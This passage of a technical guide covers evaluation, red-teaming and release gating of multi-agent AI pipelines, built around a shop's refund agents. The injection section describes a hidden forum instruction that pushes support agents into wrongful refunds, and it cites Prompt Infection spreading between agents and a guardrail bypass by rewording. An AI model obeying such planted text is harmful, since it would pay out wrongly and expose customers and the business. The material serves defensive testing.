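Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable approach. It raised the sepsis score by 31.8 points and brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender task, the combination added 8.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the lead alone and 5.3 for the specification alone. Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on that task. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams got their best ethics scores when they had both an independent ethics lead and a safety document.

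These experiments used only Claude models. The tasks also forced a trade-off, so a higher safety score meant higher costs or fewer views.

The shop could write down what justifies a refund and make one component responsible for checking that each refund qualifies. To test this, it could plant a problem outside each agent's normal task. For example, the reply model could receive a record of a refund to the wrong customer, and the test would pass only if the pipeline raised an alarm instead of sending an email. The lead agent shouldn't be able to override all the others, though, because that would make it the most useful one for an attacker to control.

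### Agents that serve different customers

The shop runs many copies of its pipeline at once, and they can conflict, for example when two customers want the last replacement kettle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this kind of conflict by comparing a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of code changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

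Teams generally did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when agents could message one another. With the shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

A team lead helped with the shared budget, much as the safety lead helped Srinivasan and colleagues' programmers. But the lead made almost no difference to group orders, where unread messages seem to have been the main problem. One user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent this request, but had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time.

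When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change and 47.4% succeeded with a lead agent supervising. The success rate was 73.1% when ordinary code blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, the lead agent would have appeared to fix nearly half of the failures. A team should therefore find out why its agents fail before adding another agent to supervise them.

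### Simulating a wrong, slow or silent agent

Engineers have long tested networks and servers with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. In an agent pipeline, test software can intercept a message between agents and change, delay or drop it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching traces with and without the fault.

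Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected 15,882 faults into teams of agents working on 100 tasks. The task failed in 80.2% of these runs. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. Failures caused by incomplete messages were the most likely to be silent, at 76.2%. Failures were never silent when the final hand-over of evidence didn't arrive at all. The problem with incomplete messages comes partly from the scoring, since a run could fail for lack of evidence even if its final answer was correct.

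When agents worked in a simple sequence, only 3.3% of runs with faults succeeded. This rose to 53.0% when the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the decision. Switching models fixed at most 4.5% of the failures. The direct route helped only with faults that occurred after the evidence was ready, and only if the same fault did not affect both routes.

Zhou and colleagues also tested checks that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. In a small set of tests, the checks raised the success rate for incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates fixed different failures, so a team needs both kinds of protection.

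The shop can replace the research agent with a short program that misbehaves in a chosen way:

| Simulated fault | What the program does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reports a recall that isn't on any saved page | No refund until code has confirmed the recall |
| Incomplete | Leaves out the source address | The orchestrator asks for the summary again |
| Slow | Sends the summary after the time limit | The customer gets at most one refund |
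| Silent | Sends nothing | The orchestrator passes the case to a person |
| Out of date | Sends a summary from another customer's case | The orchestrator rejects it by case number |

The orchestrator is ordinary code, so most of these tests take little compute and are repeatable. The test in which an agent is wrong needs repeated runs if a model decides whether to accept the summary. Every test should also check the trace. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, every run with a fault succeeded, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them.

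### Following an injected instruction through the pipeline

An attacker can cause similar errors on purpose. Suppose someone hides a message in a forum thread, claiming that the maker has confirmed the kettle's fault and telling support assistants to refund owners without requiring a return.

The page reader returns the text of the thread, including text that a human visitor wouldn't see. The research agent might ignore the message, attribute its claim to an anonymous post, or repeat the claim as fact. If it repeats the claim as fact, the summary may no longer contain the attacker's wording or the forum's address, so a filter for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

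The orchestrator then gives the summary to the action agent, which is prompted to rely on the research agent's findings. The action agent calls the refund tool, and the tool's checks on the order and amount don't stop the payment. By this stage, the attack may be a false statement instead of an instruction. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data doesn't protect against false statements.

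Some injected instructions also copy themselves. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues cite Prompt Infection, a demonstration in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent even though the agents didn't share all their messages. They also warn that an agent contacted through A2A, a common protocol for communication between agents, may be able to identify the agent that called it but not who made the original request. Poisoned memory can carry an attack into later conversations, so after each attack the shop should test a conversation with a second, innocent customer without clearing the agents' memory first.

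The shop can test each hand-over between agents with harmless markers. In each saved web page, it puts an instruction for the agent reading the page to include a particular nonsense word in its output, with a different word for each page. Ordinary code then searches the trace for these words to find where an instruction came from and how far it spread.

If the marker word appears in the summary, the research agent may have obeyed the page or may have quoted it as a warning. The test therefore needs a second marker for actions, such as a request to look up a fictional order number. If the action agent calls the order tool with that number, the instruction reached it and changed what it did.

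Suppose the instruction reaches the summary in 40 of 200 runs, and the action agent looks up the fictional order in 10 of those 40. The first hand-over lets through 20% of attacks and the second lets through 25% of those, so 5% pass both. Multiplying the two rates doesn't assume independence, because the second rate counts only runs in which the attack passed the first hand-over.

If few attacks reach the summary, the shop can also test the action agent alone by putting the instruction directly into fixed summaries. Otherwise, if the research agent blocks most attacks, the shop could miss that the action agent is vulnerable to them until someone changes the research agent's model.

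A model may respond differently to a marker than to a real attack. It may follow a harmless request but refuse a harmful one, or ignore a nonsense word but act on a plausible lie about a recall. The suite therefore also needs realistic false claims, which the shop can test safely with a simulated payment service.

### Attack success and task success

Two rates summarise the results:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's goal happens / all attacked runs

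task success under attack = attacked runs in which the customer's task is completed correctly / all attacked runs

The team has to define the attacker's goal as something it can check, such as a refund issued without valid grounds. Partial successes are also worth recording. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several other measures, including the rate of unsafe actions and the rate at which agents act outside their roles.

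A pipeline that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it's useless to customers. Suppose the shop's pipeline completes 92% of ordinary tasks correctly. In 200 attacked runs, it makes 6 wrongful refunds (a 3% attack success rate) and completes 150 tasks correctly (75% task success under attack). The attacker rarely gets money, but can still stop many customers from getting help by posting hostile text on pages that the research agent often reads.

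The shop can't reuse a published attack success rate, because the rate depends on the models, the tools, the attacker's goal and the choice of attacks. Published results do show that some attacks work reliably, as Khan's did on his copy of Cline's repository. The tracer experiment in *From Spark to Fire* suggests that adding reviewers won't necessarily stop a false claim, although the researchers planted the error directly rather than through a web page. Newer models may resist more attacks, so the shop has to test its own pipeline and repeat the tests when it changes a model.

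### Attackers who adapt

Many teams test with a fixed list of attack texts. Suppose the shop runs 100 texts twice each and gets two wrongful refunds, an attack success rate of 1%. If both refunds came from the same text, that text worked both times, and a real attacker who found it would have no reason to use the other 99.

An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. If the research agent ignores a claim from a forum, the attacker can try a page that looks like the maker's website. In GitLost, researchers got past GitHub's guardrails by rewording their request. A fixed list of attacks can't adapt to the pipeline's defences, so its success rate is usually lower than a determined attacker's.

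The list of known attacks also gets easier to pass over time, because developers add instructions and filters until those attacks fail, and suppliers may train their models on public attack collections. As with other overfitted tests, the results can improve much more than the product does. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues raise a related problem with detectors for text that manipulates the choice of model. These detectors have high reported accuracy, but they weren't tested against attackers who adapt to them.

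A better test gives the attacker a goal, a description of the defences and a budget of attempts. The attacker can be a security specialist, or a language model that reads the result of each attempt and revises the text. The shop should report how many attempts each success took and what share of attackers succeeded within the budget. If an attacker gets a refund on the 30th attempt, "one success in 30" understates the danger, because the attacker can now reuse the text that worked. The team should rerun that text many times to measure how often it works.

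Even an adaptive test that finds nothing shows only that these attackers failed with this budget. Attackers with more time, a better model or a different idea might succeed.

Fixed lists are still useful for catching regressions. They are quick enough to run on every release candidate, and when an attack text that used to fail now works, the shop can trace the regression to a specific change. The shop can run adaptive tests less often, such as before it adds a tool or changes a model, and add each successful attack to the list. It should also write several variants of each attack and hold some out, as with ordinary scenarios.

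## Turning test results into a release decision

Suppose the online shop releases only versions of its agent pipeline that handle at least 85% of runs correctly, and a candidate version gets 45 of 50 test runs right. That is 90%, but another 50 runs of the same version could easily give 84% or 96%. The release gate, the rule for releasing, holding or rejecting a candidate, has to allow for this variation.

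### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Bhardwaj's testing framework, AgentAssay, uses the Wilson interval. With an observed success rate p̂ in n runs, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The candidate passes if the lower end is at or above the threshold, and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a person has to decide.

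| Runs | Correct | 95% interval | Result with an 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

A gate that only compared 90% with 85% would have released the candidate after 50 runs. When the gate uses the interval, a version whose true rate is exactly 85% has only about a 2.5% chance of passing. But good versions often get an inconclusive result. The candidate needs at least 180 successes in 200 runs, and a version whose true rate is 90% reaches that number only slightly more than half the time. Passing such a version 90% of the time would take roughly 470 runs.

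The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Twenty scenarios run ten times each give 200 results but cover only 20 different requests, so they are weak evidence of how the pipeline will handle other customers' requests. Bhardwaj adds that a supplier may update the model during the test, or return saved answers to repeated prompts, which makes the pipeline look more consistent than it is.

### Comparing the candidate with the baseline

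A fixed threshold can miss a regression. If the version in service gets 96% right and the candidate gets 90%, the candidate may pass an 85% threshold even though customers will notice the difference. The release gate therefore also has to compare the two versions.

The number of runs this takes depends on the size of the fall the shop wants to detect. Let p_b and p_c be the true success rates of the baseline and the candidate, and let δ be the difference between them. Let α be the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and β the chance of missing a real fall of δ. Each version then needs about

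n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

runs. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of success, this gives (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215 runs of each version. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745.

For routine builds, Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario and says this is enough to detect drops in pass rate of 15 points or more. But if the baseline also has only 30 runs, the test would detect a drop from 90% to 75% less than half the time. It would reliably detect only drops of about 31 points or more.

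Another weakness of AgentAssay's rule is that it reports a regression only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least δ. This keeps trivial differences from blocking a release. But if δ is 10 points and the true fall is also 10 points, the observed fall will be under 10 about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of these regressions however many runs the shop does. δ should be well below the smallest fall that the shop needs to catch.

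A test that finds no significant fall hasn't shown that the candidate is as good as the baseline. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) separates two rules that teams can easily confuse. Let D be the measured change in quality, σ its standard error and ε the loss the team will tolerate. With z = 1.645,

no detected harm: D + zσ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − zσ ≥ −ε

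In the paper's example, the candidate is actually 0.20 worse, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The first rule releases it 56% of the time and the second 0.08% of the time. The first rule also rewards careless testing, because fewer runs increase the standard error and make the rule easier to satisfy.

The shop should use a non-inferiority test for anything it must not lose, but this takes many runs. If both versions are right 90% of the time, it needs about 617 runs of each for a 90% chance of showing that the candidate is no more than 5 percentage points worse.

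Small losses that a tolerance allows can also add up over time. If each release is 2 points worse than the last, ten releases take the shop from 90% to 70%, though each may be within a 5-point tolerance. *TAME* (2026) tested acceptance rules for systems that repeatedly change themselves. When each version could score up to 0.05 below the one it replaced, one variant of the rule let a category of tasks lose more than 0.2 in up to 58% of trials. With the same tolerance, comparing each version with the original reduced this to about 1%. The shop should therefore compare candidates with a fixed reference version as well as with the latest release.

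### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

If a candidate fails its first five runs, there is little point in running it 200 more times. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that evaluates the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the candidate.

Suppose the shop will accept a version that gets 90% right and wants to reject one that gets 80% right. After each run, the test asks how much more likely that result would be at 80% than at 90%, and adds the logarithm of the answer to a running total:

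success: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

The shop accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good version (α) and a 10% chance of passing a bad one (β). It then stops testing when the total reaches one of two limits:

pass at ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

reject at ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = +2.89

A version is rejected when the total reaches the upper limit of 2.89. At that point, the results are at least e^2.89 = 18 times as likely for a bad version as for a good one. This holds for every sequence of results that leads to rejection, so a bad version is at least 18 times as likely to be rejected as a good one. Bad versions are rejected about 90% of the time, so good ones are rejected at most about 90% / 18 = 5% of the time. The lower limit follows in the same way.

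Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to reject. To find the average length of the test, divide the average final total by the average change per run. At a true rate of 90%, each run changes the total by 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.037 on average. The test ends near −2.25 in 95% of cases and near +2.89 in the rest, which averages −1.99. So it takes about 54 runs. At a true rate of 80% the average is also about 54, while a test of fixed length with the same error rates needs about 101. (For this example Bhardwaj prints 52 and 34 runs against 109, but those figures don't follow from the paper's own formulas.)

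The test is slowest for a version in between. At about 85%, it takes 80 runs on average, and a single test can take much longer. The shop therefore needs to set a maximum number of runs and treat the result as inconclusive if the test reaches it without a decision.

This test needs far fewer than 215 runs partly because it compares the candidate with a fixed standard of 90%, while the earlier formula compares two versions whose rates are both unknown.

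### Trying again until it passes

Unlike Wald's limits, an ordinary significance test doesn't allow for a check after every run. Repeating a fixed-length test as results arrive, and stopping at the first significant one, produces too many false alarms (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026). Their paper, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, uses a method that works like betting. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis, for example that the update is no better than the baseline. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. A team can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true.

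The method uses several such bets to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. This is often more useful than pass or fail because it distinguishes "about the same", which may justify releasing a cheaper model, from "not enough data", which means more tests are needed.

Teams can also make this mistake by rerunning a whole gate until it passes. If a gate wrongly passes an inadequate version 10% of the time, that version has a 61% chance of passing at least once in nine runs. Maiorano's tests with simulated customers offer a possible example. The gate promoted 1 of 21 runs, the last of nine listed for that day. Its pass rate was exactly the 70% threshold, with an interval of 60% to 77%. The product was changing during this period, so the last run may have tested a better version, but a three-outcome gate would still have classed the result as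 inconclusive.

A developer who tries many prompts and submits the best one causes a similar problem. If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 90%, and each gets 100 runs, the best will score about 95% by luck. *BRIDGE* (2026) therefore uses one set of data to choose an update and another to judge it, and accepts the update only if the lower bound on its gain exceeds a set margin. The shop can keep the data separate by choosing the prompt on the visible scenarios and running the gate on the held-out ones. Each release identifier should get one planned test, and the gate's log should include every attempt.

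### Fifty scenarios and fifty chances of a false alarm

A single test on the shop's overall success rate can miss regressions, because an average can hide them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. In upgrades that raised the average score by up to 7.3 points, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. The study tested single questions, and an agent pipeline has more ways for one kind of task to get worse while others improve.

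Testing every scenario separately creates the opposite problem. With 50 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a candidate that is no worse than the baseline has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of setting off at least one false alarm. If a single alarm blocks a release, teams will soon switch the gate off.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Each test produces a p-value, which is the chance of a fall at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The team sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/50 = 0.00100, the next with 0.05/49 = 0.00102, the third with 0.05/48 = 0.00104, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Every scenario before that point counts as a regression. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.00101 and 0.003, only the first two scenarios count as regressions.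 The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.00100, so it would miss the second.

The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. If one scenario's pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, a test with 215 runs of each version has about a 44% chance of detecting the fall, compared with 90% without the correction. Restoring that 90% chance takes about 478 runs of each version for every scenario.

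The Holm correction makes false alarms less likely to block good candidates, but it doesn't protect customers from bad ones. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that if the gate releases every candidate that has no significant regression, a stricter standard of significance lets more candidates through.

If the candidate instead has to be shown to be good enough on every scenario, no correction is needed. A candidate that is bad on one scenario has at most a 5% chance of passing that scenario's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of being released, regardless of its results on the other 49. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses this argument to validate updates. But a good candidate also has to pass all 50 tests. If it passes each one with a probability of 90% and the tests are independent, it passes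 them all only 0.5% of the time.

A compromise is to put the scenarios into a few groups, such as refunds, product questions and complaints. With five groups of ten scenarios, the strictest Holm limit is 1%, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one group takes about 326 runs of each version, or 33 per scenario. But each group's result is an average, which can hide a large fall in one scenario. If one of the ten falls from 90% to 50%, the group's result falls by only 4 points. Grouping is therefore suitable for ordinary quality, but any scenario that must never get worse needs its own rule.

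### What a clean result can rule out

Wrongful refunds should be so rare that the tests may not produce any. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

A pipeline that makes one wrongful refund in 1,000 requests would get through 300 runs without a failure 74% of the time. At 10,000 requests a month, it would make about ten wrongful refunds. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the shop wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate of 1%, it has to plan for about 473 runs from the start.

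*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that every safety scenario should succeed in all of its three to five repeats. An agent that breaks a rule 10% of the time would still pass all five repeats 59% of the time. If 60 scenarios each have five clean repeats, the 300 clean runs are good evidence that the average failure rate is below 1%, but not good evidence about any single scenario.

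It is usually better to use ordinary code to make rare but expensive failures impossible than to rely on testing the whole pipeline. For example, a few unit tests of the refund tool's cap give more assurance about overpayments than thousands of full pipeline runs.

### Experiments with AgentAssay

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 runs with five models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227. In the first 5,250 runs, the most verbose model produced over five times as many tokens per run as the least verbose, and the slowest took 21 times as long as the fastest.

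The other runs compared five ways to check for a regression. A fixed test used 100 runs and a sequential test used 22, which is 78% fewer. The agents passed every run, so each sequential test stopped at the same point. A team can therefore expect that reduction for an agent that never fails. For an agent that gets 90% right, the calculation above suggests a reduction of about 46%.

A third method compared "behavioural fingerprints", lists of 14 numbers that summarise a trace, including how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass rates detected none, though the paper's text and tables give somewhat different figures. However, nobody had introduced a regression into the agents, and the pass rate had not fallen, so the pass-rate tests were right to find nothing. Without a known change to check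 against, the fingerprint detections could be real changes in behaviour or false alarms. Even a real change may be harmless, such as an agent giving shorter answers.

The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from a method that analyses recorded traces without new runs. This method can check old behaviour against a new rule, but it can't test a new candidate, which has no traces yet. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that regression tests need new runs of the candidate.

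The experiments show that a build pipeline can collect the traces and calculate the statistics with few resources, but they don't establish how often the gate catches a regression. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested its release gate by deliberately making two harmful changes to the prompt of an application that handles support tickets, and running each change on two datasets. The gate rejected all four combinations. One change lowered the share of outputs that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points on the two datasets, which almost any gate would catch. The other lowered it by 8 and 2 points. A 2-point fall is hard to tell from chance, so a team that wants a gate this sensitive also has to measure how often it rejects an unchanged version.

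### A gate in use for four weeks

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a gate in use. It covers a chat product that answers questions about marketing data. Maiorano later tested the same product with simulated customers. The product's eight agents screen incoming messages, add background to them, work out what the user wants, answer common questions, look things up, carry out tasks, make conversation and write the reply. At the time of the first study, only the company's own staff used the product.

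Every merge to the main branch started a test run. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, there were 38 evaluations on five measures:

| Measure | Threshold | Range in 38 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
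| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with the required sources | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The gate promoted versions that met all five thresholds, rejected those that scored below 70% of any threshold, and held the rest for a person to examine. Of the 38 versions, it promoted 36, rejected two and held none.

The gate was fast enough to run on every merge. The median evaluation took just under seven minutes, and each additional test added about six seconds. The largest set, with 133 tests, took about 13 minutes.

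The evidence that the gate made good decisions is much weaker. Both rejections came from the same measure, sources, which was at 50% in the first two evaluations. The two rejections may well have had the same cause. The other four measures never missed a threshold, so the study can't show whether they would detect a problem.

Maiorano tested the value of each measure by removing it and recalculating the gate's decisions. Removing the measure for sources would have let the gate promote two versions with severe failures, while removing the safety measure would have changed nothing. But Maiorano counted a version as a severe failure because the gate rejected it, and both rejections came from the measure for sources, so removing that measure was bound to "miss" both failures. An independent test would need some other record of which versions were bad, such as user complaints.

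The study also reports that no promoted version led to a rejection in a later evaluation. This result has the same problem, because both decisions came from the same gate.

The safety score changed only when the set of tests changed, so it didn't distinguish between releases. It was 97% in all nine evaluations with 59 tests, 98% in all four with 88 and 96% in all eight with 106. It was also the same across evaluations of each other size.

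None of the 38 evaluations had enough tests to show that a version met the 95% safety threshold. Even if all 133 tests in the largest set had been safety tests, a score of 97% would have a Wilson lower bound of about 92.5%. Two evaluations had only 13 tests, and passing all 13 gives a lower bound of 77%, which is below even the 80% threshold for completed tasks. If the gate had used the Wilson interval, every version it promoted would have been inconclusive on safety.

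To check the gate's verdicts on single answers, Maiorano gave two people and a judge model 20 test cases that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. All three agreed poorly with the gate, with a kappa of 0.13 for the judge model and 0.17 and 0.00 for the two people. The two people's kappa with each other was only 0.36.

The judge accepted 13 of the 20 failed cases. Of the 20, 16 had failed for being too slow and four for taking the wrong route through the agents. Neither fault is visible in the text of an answer, which explains part of the disagreement and is a good reason to measure response time and routing separately from content.

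More worryingly, the judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features. The judge may be wrong about some of these, but if it is mostly right, the gate's average of 98% for completed tasks is much too high, because the automatic checks miss many faults that customers would care about.

The thresholds were also loose compared with the product's normal performance. Before the study, the product completed about 92% to 95% of tasks. With a threshold of 80%, the gate would have promoted a version that had fallen from 95% to 81%. A comparison with the baseline would have caught the drop.

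### Safety limits as vetoes

Song gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance boundary, such as leaking personal data. Suppose the shop gave quality a weight of 90% and safety a weight of 10%, and the baseline never broke the rule:

baseline: 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 100 = 87.4

candidate: 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 96 = 91.5

The candidate wins easily. A larger weight for safety would change this result, but a large enough improvement in quality could still offset some leaks. An average makes sense only if the shop would accept that exchange. A customer whose address has leaked gains nothing from better answers to other customers.

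A candidate that misses a safety limit should therefore not be released, however good its other results are. Maiorano's gate has separate thresholds, which is better than an average, but it rejects a candidate outright only when a score falls below 70% of its threshold. For safety that is 66.5%, so a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would only be held for review. Citations and prompt injection need different rejection percentages.

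The shop's gate might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No refund is above the price paid | Every test of the refund tool passes | Reject |
| Under 1% of ordinary requests lead to a wrongful refund | 300 runs without one | Hold and investigate |
| Under 5% of attacks lead to a wrongful refund | Upper end of the interval below 5% | Hold and investigate |
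| At least 85% of tasks succeed | Lower end of the interval at or above 85% | Run more tests, then ask a person |
| The candidate is at most 5 points worse than the reference version | Lower end of the interval for the change above −5 points | Run more tests, then ask a person |
| Under 5% of valid requests get refused | Upper end of the interval below 5% | Run more tests, then ask a person |

Failing any of the first three rows blocks the release. Only the first row can require a perfect result, because ordinary code enforces that rule. No known method makes a model immune to prompt injection, so requiring zero successful attacks would either block every release or encourage the shop to test with weak attacks. The limit should depend on how much an attacker can take, which the agents' permissions determine. If 6 of 200 attacks produce wrongful refunds, the rate is 3%, but the upper end of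 the confidence interval is 6.4%, which is above the limit, so the shop would have to hold that version.

An inconclusive result should also have different consequences for safety and quality. Song counts it as a failure for safety rules, while for quality rules the team leaves it out of the success rate and reports it separately. Counting it as a failure is the right default for safety, because a broken judge model or a test that keeps timing out could otherwise let a dangerous version through. For quality, the team should limit how many results it leaves out, since difficult cases may be the most likely to produce no verdict.

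The last row is there because a pipeline can satisfy every veto by refusing all refunds. Song limits "avoidable abstentions" in the same gate. These are cases in which the agent refused or called in a person even though it had the evidence and authority to act.

The people or programs that improve the pipeline shouldn't be able to loosen its release gate. Song forbids automated optimisers from changing the criteria that decide their own success, and the same rule makes sense for developers working to a deadline. The shop can keep the thresholds in the repository and require someone who isn't working on the candidate to approve any change to them.

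Maiorano's later study shows how such changes can affect release decisions. The limit on response time had risen from 15 to 25 seconds as the test set grew, and the gate rejected a version only if its pass rate was below 60%. It held 29 of 83 evaluations and rejected none. The two versions that the gate rejected in the first study had completed all their tasks, so under the new rule it would presumably have held them instead, even though half of the answers that needed sources had none.

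## Staged rollout and rollback

A release gate tests a candidate only on requests someone has collected or invented. In production, customers ask things nobody thought of, the research agent opens pages that changed overnight, and many cases run at once. Commey therefore relies on offline tests to catch known failures and evaluation on live traffic to find new ones. For the same reason, teams release a candidate to a few customers first and make sure they can roll back to the baseline.

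According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that the technique can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. The estimate is for ordinary software, where a fault often shows up as a crash or an error code, whereas an AI agent can issue a wrongful refund without causing either.

### Four ways to limit exposure

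In a shadow run, the online shop copies each live request to the candidate and discards the candidate's answers, so customers see only the baseline's answers. In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of customers for a limited time, while the rest stay on the baseline as a control group. In a blue/green release, the shop keeps two complete copies of the product, installs the candidate on the idle one and switches traffic to it. A feature flag is a setting that turns on a new behaviour for chosen customers without a new installation.

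| Method | What it adds to offline tests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Real requests, current web pages, real load | No customer responds to the candidate |
| Canary | Customers' replies, complaints and repeat requests | Some customers suffer from any fault |
| Blue/green release | The complete product under full traffic | After the switch, a fault reaches everyone |
| Feature flag | The effect of one change on chosen customers | The new code is already on every server |

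Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against judging a full switch to a new version by comparing the days before and after it. If the switch happens on a Monday, the team may be comparing a working day with a weekend, when customers use the service differently. A blue/green release avoids this problem if the team moves traffic gradually and keeps both versions in service. Rollback is quick because only the routing changes, but the team pays for twice as many machines. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, recommends using feature flags and blue/green releases together with canaries. Code behind a flag can still crash a server before anyone turns the flag on.

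Monitoring has to track the canary and the current version separately. In Google's example, a canary that fails 20% of its requests and gets 5% of the traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which is easy to mistake for noise.

The shop should also assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that each case stays with one version from start to finish. Otherwise, the canary might promise a refund and the baseline might refuse it when the customer writes again. The complaint would then count against the wrong version.

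### Shadow runs need simulated tools

If the baseline and the candidate both handle the customer's message about the kettle with live tools, the customer gets two $60 refunds. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends suppressing the candidate's side effects. But if the refund tool returns nothing, the candidate may retry or ask for help, and the shop learns little about how the candidate would behave in service.

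ShadowAgent, a small library presented on the programmers' site DEV Community, records each call the agent tries to make and returns a fixed answer, such as a status of "ok". This lets the agent continue, but it's too crude for refunds. An order lookup that returns only "ok" gives the agent no order data, and a refund tool that always succeeds doesn't show what the candidate does when a refund is refused.

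A better simulation gives the candidate a private copy of the customer's order, taken when the message arrived. The real refund code runs against this copy, with a simulated payment service behind it, so a later lookup shows the refund. If the candidate instead read the live database a few seconds late, it would find the baseline's refund already there and not issue its own, which would look like a regression.

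Read-only tools can also cause problems. A shadowed web search sends the customer's question to an outside company a second time and uses up the shop's search quota. The two versions also need separate memories and caches. Google points out that with a shared cache, copied traffic can make the candidate look faster than it is.

Even a good simulation is realistic only up to the first reply, because the customer's next message answers the baseline's email. If the candidate asked for a photograph and the baseline didn't, the customer won't send one. So a shadow run is best for comparing first decisions, with a person reviewing the cases where only one version would have paid. It also roughly doubles the model calls for each copied request, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, considers worthwhile for finding faults before customers do.

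### From candidate to committed release

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a release procedure with four states. It is meant for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memories and tools, but it also suits changes written by people. The shop could use it for release 26c9, which lets the action agent accept a reported recall as proof of a fault:

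1. Candidate: the team freezes the version. If anyone uses the results of the next step to improve it, the improved version needs fresh test cases.
2. Audit passed: the candidate beats the baseline on at least one goal by a margin worth having. It stays within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on everything the team wants to protect, and it passes mandatory checks such as tool permissions.
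3. Canary: the candidate serves real customers within limits. Besides the share of traffic, the team can limit which tools it uses, how many calls it makes, what data it reads and how much it spends.
4. Committed: the candidate has met criteria that the team fixed before the canary began, and becomes the new baseline.

An inconclusive audit leaves the baseline in service, as a failed one does. A failed canary also triggers a rollback.

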